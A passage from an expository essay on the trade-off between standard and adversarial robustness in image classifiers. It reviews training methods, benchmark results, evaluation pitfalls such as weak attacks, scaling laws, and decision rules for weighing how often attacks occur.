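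$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. The second measures how far an attacker can shift the network's predictions, whether or not those predictions were right. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical. The parameter $\beta$, which the original paper writes as $1/\lambda$, weights the second term. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a training method that needs less computation, uses $\beta=6$ when it runs TRADES for comparison.

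If $\beta$ is close to zero, the network mostly learns to be accurate on ordinary pictures. If it is extremely large, the best solution can be to give every picture the same answer, which no attacker can change. The original experiments show what happens in between:

| $\beta$ | CIFAR-10 standard | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST standard | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
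| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 gains about four points of robust accuracy for each point of standard accuracy lost. Raising it from 1 to 5 gains only about one point for each point lost. On the easier MNIST digits, raising $\beta$ over the whole range lowers standard accuracy by a quarter of a point.

The CIFAR-10 robust figures are probably too high, because they come from a 20-step PGD attack. Researchers now usually report results under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) retrained the same type of network with TRADES and measured 52.1% robust accuracy under PGD but 47.6% under AutoAttack.

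Changing $\beta$ trades standard accuracy for robust accuracy or the reverse, but a better training objective can improve both. The original TRADES paper compared a larger network trained with $\beta=1$ with Mądry and colleagues' model, using the same architecture and attack. TRADES had higher standard accuracy (88.6% against 87.3%) and higher robust accuracy (49.1% against 47.0%), so the older method had lost some accuracy unnecessarily.

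### More data and less memorising

Robustness can require much more data, so adding data is an obvious remedy. The extra pictures don't need human labels, because the second TRADES term doesn't use any. In robust self-training, a standard network guesses labels for unlabelled pictures, and adversarial training then uses these newly labelled pictures along with the original data. Wang, Ye and colleagues prove that in the two-cloud model of Schmidt and colleagues, about $\sqrt d$ unlabelled examples can close the gap between standard and robust learning. Designers can also add synthetic pictures from a generative model, one of the techniques behind recent robust models.

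Extra data doesn't automatically raise both accuracies. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that TRADES scored 85.7% standard and 54.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while robust self-training, which uses extra data, scored 84.8% and 57.3%. But a designer can trade some of this roughly three-point gain in robustness for standard accuracy by lowering $\beta$, the weight on robustness.

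Regularisation discourages a network from memorising its training data and takes fewer resources than collecting more data. Adversarially trained networks are especially prone to memorising. Late in training, their robust accuracy keeps rising on the training pictures but falls on new ones. One remedy trains the network on another network's graded predictions instead of all-or-nothing labels, and averages its weights over many points in training to get the final weights. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, this raised standard accuracy from 87.2% to 88.3% and robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.5%.

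Much of the memorising involves a minority of difficult pictures. Lee and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures by how often networks got them wrong during training, then trained networks on only the hardest 10,000. Standard training still reached 77.6% standard accuracy, about the same as training on the easiest 10,000. Adversarial training reached 19.9% standard and 8.7% robust accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing. The hard pictures seem to contain patterns that help on ordinary inputs but almost none that still help under attack.

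Leaving out the hardest 10,000 pictures raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered standard accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. The designer needs a way to train the network on hard pictures without forcing it to be certain about them.

### New training methods from 2026

Lee and colleagues' solution is to soften the labels of hard pictures. An ordinary label assigns all the probability to one class. Their method, DPLS, moves some of it to the other classes, and moves more the harder the picture is. Three other methods from 2026, HICAT, RAAT and SAFT, also report gains in both accuracies over an earlier method:

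| Method and what it improves on | Pictures | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPLS, added to TRADES | CIFAR-100 | 60.8% → 63.3% | 28.1% → 29.7% |
| HICAT, compared with DHAT | ImageNet | 65.9% → 67.1% | 41.7% → 42.9% |
| RAAT, added to ReBAT | CIFAR-10 | 82.1% → 82.8% | 50.7% → 51.7% |
| SAFT, compared with LoRA | CIFAR-10 | 79.5% → 82.6% | 38.6% → 41.6% |

The rows use different networks and starting points, so they can't be used to rank the methods, and nobody has shown that combining the methods would add their gains together. DPLS also doesn't always improve standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it raised the robust accuracy of TRADES by about a point but lowered standard accuracy by 0.3 points.

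Wang, Ye and colleagues, who developed RAAT, studied pictures that a network classifies correctly but can misclassify after an alteration of only 0.8/255. Training with weaker alterations of these pictures improved standard accuracy and hardly changed robust accuracy. Full-strength alterations had apparently complicated the boundary between classes for no benefit. RAAT therefore alters these pictures less. It also trains the network so that its prediction for a blend of two altered copies of a picture matches the blend of its predictions for the unaltered copies. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, however, RAAT's standard accuracy was about a point below that of the best competing method, and the developers list the amount of computation it needs as an unsolved problem.

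Besides adversarial pictures, some training methods create pictures altered to make the network more confident in the right answer, and use its predictions on them as a target. Luo and colleagues found that the added confidence often came from the background instead of the object. Their earlier method, DHAT, subtracted the background's influence from every target, which discarded useful evidence because many kinds of object tend to appear in particular surroundings. Their newer method, HICAT, estimates whether each picture's background helps or misleads, and subtracts its influence accordingly. This requires a second altered copy of every picture and a separately trained estimator. The network also still memorises training pictures. On ImageNet, HICAT's robust accuracy was 8.7 points higher on training pictures than on new ones, compared with 9.5 for DHAT.

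SAFT is a method of adversarial training for large models that have already had standard training. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) found that 5% of a model's parameters received about two thirds of the total adjustment signal during adversarial training. SAFT identifies these parameters in one pass through the data and updates only them. It outperformed LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original model and trains small additions to it. SAFT uses less memory than updating every parameter, but it saves no time because it still calculates every gradient. Updating every parameter also gave 85.0% standard accuracy, 2.5 points more than SAFT, with almost the same robust accuracy. Before any adversarial training, the model scored 96.3% on ordinary pictures and zero under attack.

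All these gains are small compared with that drop of more than ten points. They show that earlier methods lost some accuracy unnecessarily, but not how much of the remaining loss is avoidable. Other new methods still raise robust accuracy at the expense of standard accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports a modest drop in standard accuracy.

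### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

A designer can also keep the standard network and add a robust one beside it. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combine two existing networks without retraining either. For each class $i$, the combined score is

$$(1-\alpha)\,g_i(x)+\alpha\,h_i(x),\qquad \tfrac12\le\alpha\le1,$$

where $g$ comes from the standard network and $h$ from the robust one. The method rounds the standard network's output, so that $g_i$ is 1 for its favourite class and 0 for the rest.

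The combination works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6 and the picture shows a cat. On the unaltered picture, the robust network wrongly favours "dog", giving it 0.45 and "cat" 0.35, while the standard network answers "cat". "Cat" then scores 0.4 + 0.21 = 0.61 and "dog" scores 0.27, so the standard network corrects the mistake. Now suppose an attacker makes the standard network answer "dog", but the robust network still gives "cat" 0.85 and "dog" 0.05. "Cat" scores 0.51 and "dog" 0.43, so the combination still answers "cat".

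MixedNUTS strengthens this effect by transforming the robust network's outputs so that high confidence rises and low confidence falls. The transformation has three parameters, which take seconds to choose on a laptop after test attacks have run on a graphics processor for about an hour for CIFAR-100 or nearly three hours for ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the combination scored 7.86 points higher in standard accuracy than the best single robust model and only 0.87 points lower in robust accuracy. Operators can change the balance between the two accuracies without retraining by adjusting $\alpha$ while the system is in use.

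These figures deserve some trust because Bai and colleagues designed attacks against the combined system. An ordinary PGD search gets stuck because the rounded output doesn't respond to small changes in the picture, so it would have made the system look safer than it is. The method does need a good robust network to start with, and running two networks takes more computation than running one.

### Looking again

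A person can stop believing an illusion while still seeing it. Covering all of Adelson's checkerboard except tiles A and B shows that the two greys match. When the cover comes off, the tiles look different again, but the viewer now knows that they match. Similarly, someone unsure how fast a faint object is moving can time it between two marks.

New evidence can improve both kinds of accuracy at once. If the speed estimator takes nine measurements of the faint object with independent noise, their evidence adds up, and $S/\lambda$ rises from 1 to 9, as it would if the contrast tripled. The average squared error falls from 0.50 to 0.10, and the error for an object moving at speed 4 falls from 4.25 to 0.25. Changing the prior could have reduced one of these errors only by increasing the other. However, taking nine measurements takes longer than taking one.

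Repetition helps only if the errors are independent. A network that processes the same altered file nine times will make the same mistake nine times. Some designers tried to avoid this by changing the picture randomly or cleaning it up before the network processes it. Wang, Ye and colleagues list both ideas among defences that mostly failed against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. An attacker can look for an alteration that works on average across the random changes.

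A second sensor adds independent evidence. Radar measures speed from the echo's change in frequency, so a low-contrast surface that misleads a camera need not affect it. But the benefit under attack depends on how the system combines the sensors. If an attacker can fool only the camera, a car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle will still stop for a real one, but the attacker can make it brake for nothing. Requiring both sensors to agree prevents this false braking but lets the attacker hide a real obstacle. With a third independent sensor and a majority vote, fooling the camera alone can't cause either failure. Extra sensors add hardware, calibration and maintenance, and an attacker may still find an object that fools several sensors.

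A system can also reserve extra computation for doubtful inputs, provided it uses the right network to identify them. A standard network's confidence is a poor guide, because under attack the network often gives wrong answers with nearly full confidence. The robust network in a MixedNUTS pair is more suitable. If its top class leads every other class by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is 0.67 when $\alpha$ is 0.6, the standard network can't change the result. A designer could therefore run the robust network first and the standard one only when the lead is smaller. An attacker could still slow the system by sending inputs that always trigger the second step, but the answers would be the same as if both networks had always run.

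### Detecting attacks and declining to answer

A detector is meant to recognise altered inputs so the system can reject them. Feature squeezing, for example, simplifies the picture by reducing the number of colours or blurring it slightly, then compares the network's predictions before and after. The prediction should stay much the same for an ordinary picture, but it may change for an altered one because simplifying the picture can stop a finely tuned alteration from working.

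Such detectors can do well against attackers who don't know about them, but an attacker who does know can search for inputs that fool the classifier without triggering the detector. Mądry and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, and another from that year whose title includes the finding that "ensembles of weak defenses are not strong". Wang, Ye and colleagues also include feature squeezing in their list of mostly failed defences. A detector is a classifier too, so it has the same weakness as the network it protects unless its designer also makes it robust.

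A detector's false alarms can lower standard accuracy even when nobody attacks. Rejecting 2% of ordinary pictures lowers it by up to two percentage points, unless a person or a slower system handles the rejected pictures.

A system can also decline to answer whenever it is unsure, without trying to work out why. A standard network's confidence is a poor guide to when it should decline. GoogLeNet was far more confident when it mistook an altered picture of a panda for a gibbon than when it correctly identified the original, so a threshold of 90% would have rejected the right answer and accepted the wrong one. MixedNUTS shows that the confidence of robust networks is more informative. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) trains networks for selective classification, in which a model answers only some of its inputs, and tests them on ordinary, attacked and naturally degraded pictures.

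A network with low accuracy has to decline many pictures to make its remaining answers reliable. In one of that paper's comparisons on CIFAR-100, ordinary adversarial training gave 60.6% standard and 27.6% robust accuracy. For 90% of its answers to be right, such a network would have to decline about a third of ordinary pictures and more than two thirds of attacked ones, even if it declined only pictures it would have misclassified. A real network would also decline some it would have classified correctly, so it would have to decline more.

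Letting a system decline to answer can reduce the conflict between the two accuracies, even in a task where no classifier can avoid it. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the first feature was right 95% of the time and the attacker could not change it, while the average of the weak features was almost always right unless attacked. Suppose a system answers only when the two agree. On ordinary inputs it answers about 95% of the time and is almost never wrong. Under attack it gives a wrong answer at most 5% of the time, even if the attacker knows the rule, because the first feature must also be wrong.

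A classifier that used only the first feature would also be wrong 5% of the time under attack, but it would answer the other 95% correctly. An attacker can force the cautious system to decline all of that 95%. Declining that often may be acceptable for a spam filter that can pass doubtful messages to a person, but it is much less acceptable for a car at speed, where an attacker may only want to stop the system from working.

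## Measuring how much standard accuracy robustness costs

Robust networks still tend to do worse on ordinary pictures, even with the improved methods above. The simplest way to measure the loss is to compare two networks of the same design, one trained normally and one adversarially. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard created by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists results for many such networks. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 classifies 76.5% of unaltered pictures correctly and none under attack. The most robust ResNet-50 on the list scores 64.0% on unaltered pictures and 35.0% under attack at a budget of 4/255. For this design, the gain in robustness came with a loss of 12.5 points of standard accuracy.

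A fair comparison also needs the same training data. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a standard WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% standard accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 92.44% standard accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy. The gap in standard accuracy is only 2.3 points, but the robust network was trained with 20 million synthetic images that were not used for the standard one. If those images would have improved the standard network too, the true loss is larger. The loss also depends on how the standard network is trained. "Wide Residual Networks", the paper that introduced this design, reports 96.0% standard accuracy, which would make the loss 3.6 points.

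### How weak attacks overstate robustness

AutoAttack reduces the risk that a weak search will make a network look more robust than it is. It runs four attacks and counts only the pictures that the network still gets right under all of them. The attacks include two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, and another that searches for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. One version of PGD searches for changes that raise the ordinary training loss. The other uses a ratio of the network's class scores, which can still guide the search when the network is extremely confident.

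The last one, Square Attack, changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help the attack. It doesn't use gradients, which show how each pixel affects the loss. A defence is therefore unlikely to get an inflated score just by making its gradients useless, as *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) points out.

Croce and colleagues give a small demonstration with 50 CIFAR-10 pictures. The network classified 46 correctly before any attack and 29 under ordinary PGD, a robust accuracy of 58%. AutoAttack's first search made the network misclassify 19 of the 46, and its second added one more, leaving 26 correct, or 52%.

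The difference between a weaker and a stronger test varies widely:

| Network | Weaker test | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, ImageNet | 63.9% (100-step PGD) | 62.3% (AutoAttack) |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 46.5% (100-step PGD) | 42.2% (AutoAttack) |
| WideResNet-28-10 with fast training, CIFAR-10 | 51.3% (50-step PGD) | 42.4% (AutoAttack) |
| Network with a neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 71.3% (AutoAttack) | 64.2% (adding attacks prepared on another network) |
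| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 18.5% (AutoAttack) | 7.4% (repeated searches) |

The first two rows come from Reznik and colleagues, the third from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), and the last two from RobustBench. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, used it in 2020 to retest more than 50 defended models. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, often by more than 10 points.

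Even AutoAttack can miss failures that an adaptive attack would find, because it is not tailored to any particular defence. MeanSparse, for example, suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. Adding it to the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench appeared to raise robust accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3%. When testers used a smoother approximation of the suppressing step to calculate gradients, robust accuracy fell to 73.1%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse.

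RobustBench tries to limit such surprises by restricting the defences it accepts. A network must have usable gradients, give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation loop while computing its output. Croce and colleagues say that defences breaking these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust. They also invite outside testers to submit better attacks, and the leaderboard shows the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each network. This is a sensible precaution, since Talluri cites a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

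AutoAttack is less useful for comparing models that were not adversarially trained. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that the attack pushes nearly all of them below 10% accuracy, which leaves little difference between their scores.

### The gap depends on the reference model

Papers on robust networks usually report standard and robust accuracy without saying how well a standard network does. Bunzel added that comparison for 186 robust models from RobustBench. VanillaBench divides them into four tracks by dataset and type of budget, and compares each model's standard accuracy with several references. The table shows how many percentage points the robust models fell short on average:

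| Track | Robust models | Best standard model | Median standard model | Matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total distance 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

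The gap to the best standard model matters to someone who could deploy any model. But it exaggerates the effect of adversarial training, because the best standard models are often larger and trained on far more data. On ImageNet, the best standard model is CoCa, a large model trained on captioned pictures from outside ImageNet, whereas 29 of the 30 robust models used no extra data. Bunzel tried to exclude standard models with extra data, but the best score stayed the same on every track. The filter relies on labels in a public listing, and it seems to have failed to exclude at least CoCa.

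Matching the architecture removes some of this bias. But some of the designs that robustness researchers use have no published standard accuracy, so 94 of the 184 matches are approximate. For WideResNet-70-16, for instance, the comparison uses the score of the smaller WideResNet-40-8. A larger network would probably score higher, so this substitution may understate the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the average gap is slightly larger for exact matches.

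The approximate matches on CIFAR-100 seem to contain a mistake. Bunzel puts the top robust model, with 75.13% standard accuracy, 20.21 points below its match, which implies a reference of 95.34%. That is WideResNet-40-8's score on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. The largest matched gap on the track, 34.48 points, is also the difference between 95.34% and the 60.86% that Croce and colleagues list for another WideResNet-70-16. The top model would be only 5.6 points behind the 80.75% that Bunzel gives for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100. The average of 14.0 points for exact matches is therefore more believable than 17.5, though it comes from just ten models.

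All these averages include old models that nobody would choose today. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 averaged 5.9 points below the best standard model in standard accuracy, about half the average gap across the track. The smallest gap on that track, 4.3 points, was for a system that, like MixedNUTS, combines a standard classifier with a robust one. On ImageNet, the average standard accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024.

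The loss of standard accuracy also depends on the perturbation budget. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* gives CIFAR-10 results for one fast training method at several budgets. The network had 89.0% standard and 76.1% robust accuracy at 2/255, 79.8% and 42.4% at 8/255, and 71.1% and 32.1% at 12/255. A designer who needs protection only against very small alterations can therefore give up much less standard accuracy. Current methods may not be able to protect against very large ones. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), ordinary adversarial training of a small network gave 47.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 but 11.5% at 32/255, barely better than guessing among ten classes.

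### Can larger models close the gap?

VanillaBench covers models from 2018 to 2024, and the newest CIFAR-10 entries in an April 2026 copy of RobustBench also date from 2024. Developers often test newer methods on modest networks. Wang, Ye and colleagues, for example, tested RAAT on ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10.

VanillaBench is missing an important model, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They adversarially trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned web pictures. It reached 83.9% standard accuracy on ImageNet and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Its standard accuracy is above the median of 82.6% for standard models in Bunzel's comparison, but 7.1 points below the best.

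Accuracy on both unaltered and attacked pictures improved with scale. A small network trained only on ImageNet scored 73.0% on unaltered pictures and 52.5% under a 20-step PGD attack. A larger one, also trained on the web pictures, scored 83.3% and 68.2% using nearly 80 times as much computation. But the results include no standard network trained on the same data, so they don't show how much robustness reduces standard accuracy at this scale.

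The outlook on CIFAR-10 is worse. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic pictures. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of the network and its training set. If the synthetic pictures were as good as real ones, the formula would be

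$$L(N,D)=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. The loss $L$ combines errors on ordinary and attacked test pictures. A second fit converts it to robust accuracy, at roughly $1.26-0.75L$.

The first two terms shrink slowly. Halving both takes a network about 18 times as large and 20 times as many pictures, and so about 370 times as much computation. The 0.48 is constant, so the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited resources. This ceiling is an extrapolation and depends on the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted another formula with a final term of 0.52, which puts the ceiling at about 87%. With the quality of synthetic pictures available to them, the first formula puts it at about 84%.

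The study also showed that earlier record holders had used networks too large for their training sets. A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder, trained with the same amount of computation, raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. The largest new network, trained on 500 million examples, reached 73.7% robust and 93.7% standard accuracy. It still had the highest confirmed robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026.

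Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. Their best network used a little over $10^{21}$. The estimate depends heavily on the target, because accuracy barely rises with more computation at that scale. Their formula gives about 88.7% at $10^{30}$ operations, and reaching 88% would take only about an eightieth as many. Even that is millions of times more than anyone has used on this problem, so further progress will have to come mainly from better methods.

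Scaling may be more favourable on other tasks. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much adversarial training a spam classifier needs before a strong attack succeeds less than 10% of the time. A model ten times as large needed ten times as much computation for its original training but only about four times as much for this defence, so the defence took a smaller share of the total as models grew. When adversarial training used a weaker attack, no model reached the target at any size.

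### Altered pictures that no longer fit their labels

Measuring robust accuracy means assuming that the original label stays correct after every permitted alteration. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this assumption on the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three people labelled the altered pictures and then the originals. On average, they labelled about 64% of the altered pictures correctly, 25 percentage points lower than for the originals.

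Some altered pictures had become too unclear to identify, and others clearly showed something else, such as a horse that now looked like a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues also gave the altered pictures to GPT-4. They counted a label as still valid if at least two of the four raters chose it, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures no longer fitted their labels. For 39% of those, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

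If people labelled all the remaining altered test pictures correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%. The finding that about a tenth of altered pictures no longer fit their labels comes from this estimate. The 727 pictures that failed the stricter rule make up only 7.3% of the test set. The difference between the two figures is partly due to ordinary human error, since people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals in this difficult group. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and some are hard to recognise even without an attack.

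Three raters are too few to estimate the human score precisely, and all three were on the research team. The study also doesn't measure how robust people are, because the attack targeted the network, and one designed for human vision might fool people more often. The close match between the human score and the predicted ceiling of 90% could be partly luck, since other versions of the scaling formula put the ceiling several points lower.

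The study's basic point holds whatever the exact percentage. Some alterations within the usual budget change what a picture shows, so 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target. To reach it, a network would have to call a picture "horse" when everyone sees a dog. Yang and colleagues measured a wide separation between CIFAR-10 classes, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because an altered picture of a horse can look like a dog without being close to any photograph of a dog in the dataset.

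Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing the invalid pictures from the test, which raises their network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for humans to 96.5%. The set of invalid pictures would probably differ for another network, because each attack depends on the network it targets. They also found that the weaker attacks used in training can make a picture ambiguous. When that happens, adversarial training teaches the network a doubtful label, which might account for some of the lost standard accuracy.

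### Costs and failures that the averages hide

A network that resists small changes to each pixel may be no better, or even worse, at handling other kinds of alteration. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The standard network got 74.4% right, while the three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. But they add that adversarial training helps on average across the 15 or so kinds of noise, blur and weather in the full test. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that larger models cope better with a mixture of random changes, masks and image corruptions. Each tenfold increase in parameters lowered the failure rate by about 13 points.

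Attackers can also choose the kind of alteration that works best. Wang, Li and colleagues tested their largest network with a limit on the combined size of all pixel changes, which allows big changes to a few pixels. Its accuracy was 46.7%, compared with 71.0% under the limit it had trained for, so an attacker free to use either would reduce its accuracy to 46.7% or less. Talluri describes a broader benchmark with nine types of attack, on which the models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could pick the most harmful one.

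An average can also hide a large loss in one class. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up a tenth of the test set, so a five-point drop in standard accuracy could come from a five-point drop in every class or a 50-point drop in one. In Dobriban and colleagues' example, the loss fell entirely on the rare class. VanillaBench and RobustBench report only overall accuracy, so a designer has to compare the standard and robust networks class by class to find such a loss.

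These accuracy figures don't account for the computation used in training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a step of adversarial training takes about nine times as many operations as a standard step. This is slightly below the earlier estimate of eleven because the search for adversarial examples doesn't need gradients for the network's weights. Wang, Li and colleagues reduced computation by training mostly on shrunken images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-size images with stronger ones. They still used about 12 times as much computation as the previous best ImageNet model, and estimate that they would have used about 250 times as much without these savings.

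Some of the computation needed for robustness can move from training to use. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that models processing both pictures and text can become much more robust with a little extra computation per answer, if their training already enables them to apply security instructions to attacked inputs. The system then uses the extra computation on ordinary inputs too, unless it can tell which inputs need it.

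## Deciding how much weight constructed inputs should get

Suppose a designer has finished two systems, one that makes fewer errors on ordinary inputs and one that makes fewer under attack, and no further training will combine their strengths. The better choice depends on how common attacks will be, how much harm each kind of error does, and what the designer wants to minimise.

### Average loss, worst loss and rules in between

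The speed estimator minimises average loss. To apply this rule, a designer estimates how often each kind of input will occur, multiplies that frequency by each system's expected loss on that kind of input, and picks the system with the lowest total. If the estimates are right, no other rule leads to less harm over many uses. But the estimates may be wrong, and an opponent can deliberately make them wrong once the system is in use.

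The minimax rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in the 1940s, needs no such estimates. The designer finds the largest loss that each system could suffer and picks the system for which it is smallest. This guarantees a limit on the loss whatever an opponent does, but it can raise the average error. In the low-contrast example, the minimax estimator of speed has twice the average error of the one with a prior, because it guards against speeds that hardly ever occur. The rule can also fail to distinguish between systems. Nearly every image classifier gets some possible picture wrong, so if an attacker may submit any picture, they all have the same worst case.

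Other rules assume that the expected distribution is mostly right. In a version that the statistician Peter Huber used in 1964, a share $q$ of the inputs could come from anywhere, and the designer minimises

$$(1-q)\,L_{\text{average}}+q\,L_{\text{worst}}.$$

At $q=0$ this is the rule of lowest average loss, and at $q=1$ it is minimax.

One such compromise is to limit how much the speed estimator can change a measurement. At the lower contrast, the estimator halves every measured speed. With a cap of 1 on the change, it would still turn 1.5 into 0.75, but it would turn 6 into 5 instead of 3. The cap would affect only about 16% of ordinary measurements.

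| Estimator | Average squared error | Squared error at speed 4 | Worst squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the measurement | 0.50 | 4.25 | Unlimited |
| Halve it, but change it by at most 1 | 0.53 | 1.97 | 2 |
| Report the measurement unchanged | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

The cap raises the average error by about 6% but keeps the error from growing without limit. Even if an opponent can choose any speed, the capped estimator has a lower total loss than the minimax estimator as long as the opponent supplies less than 32% of the inputs. Human vision may already have something like this cap, since the heavy-tailed priors that Stocker and Simoncelli inferred lower estimates of high speeds relatively little.

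The objection to compromise rules is that someone has to choose $q$ or the size of the cap, often without much evidence. Ian Goodfellow, in a part of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues that gives his own view, still thinks a rough estimate is better than either extreme. He thinks assuming that no attacker will ever appear is usually too optimistic, and assuming that one is always there is too pessimistic.

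### The break-even attack share

A designer who can't estimate the attack share precisely can at least work out how large it would have to be to justify the robust system. Let $q$ now be the attack share, the fraction of inputs that an opponent has constructed, and let an error on an attacked input do $c$ times as much harm as an ordinary error. A system's expected loss is then

$$(1-q)(1-\mathrm{SA})+q\,c\,(1-\mathrm{RA}),$$

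where SA is its standard accuracy and RA its robust accuracy. Setting the losses of the two systems equal and rearranging gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{\text{standard accuracy lost}}{c\times\text{robust accuracy gained}}.$$

If the attack share is above this break-even value, the robust system does less harm.

The same calculation works for squared errors. Suppose an opponent always shows the speed estimator a faint object at 4 standard deviations. Dropping the prior adds 0.50 to the average error on ordinary objects and subtracts 3.25 from the error on the opponent's. The ratio is 0.154, so the break-even share is 13%. At that share, the estimators with and without the prior both have an average error of 1.00, but the capped estimator's is 0.72. The break-even share compares only two systems, so a third may do better than both.

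In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, compromising between standard and robust accuracy doesn't help. One classifier has 99% standard and 1% robust accuracy, and another, which uses only the first feature, has 95% of each. Switching to the second loses 4 points of standard accuracy and gains 94 points of robust accuracy, so the two perform equally well when attacks make up about 4% of inputs. By their theorem, each point of standard accuracy given up can gain at most 19 points of robust accuracy, however many points have already been given up. A designer with the best possible classifiers should therefore use the weak features fully if attacks make up less than 5% of inputs, and ignore them if attacks are more common.

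For CIFAR-10, Bunzel lists the most robust model at 93.6% standard and 75.3% robust accuracy, and the best standard model at 99.5% standard accuracy. The robust model is therefore 5.9 points less accurate on ordinary inputs. If the standard model gets nothing right under attack, the robust model is 75.3 points more accurate on attacked inputs, and the two break even when about 7% of inputs are attacked. If an error on an attacked input does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share falls to about 1 input in 1,300.

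The break-even share is much more sensitive to some of these quantities than to others. A stronger attack lowered this model's robust accuracy to 73.1%, but this changes the break-even share by only about 0.2 points. The choice of standard model matters more. The robust model breaks even at about 3% against a model with 96.0% standard accuracy, the median among Bunzel's architecture-matched references. The relative harm of an attacked error can change the break-even share a hundredfold, and no benchmark measures it.

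Measured robustness is critical when a defence may not work at all. Gilmer and colleagues reprint a graph comparing an undefended network with two defended ones. The first defended network used adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar outputs for a picture and its altered copy. It seemed worth using if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The second used ordinary adversarial training. It was more accurate than the first on ordinary pictures and more robust than the undefended network, but it was never the best choice, however often attackers were present.

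But the 7.1% figure depended almost entirely on a weak test. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) used a stronger attack and reduced the share of pictures that the logit-pairing network classified correctly to 0.6%. If a defence gains 0.6 points of robust accuracy and loses even one point of standard accuracy, it is justified only if attackers supply more than 60% of the inputs.

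### Attackers who ignore the budget

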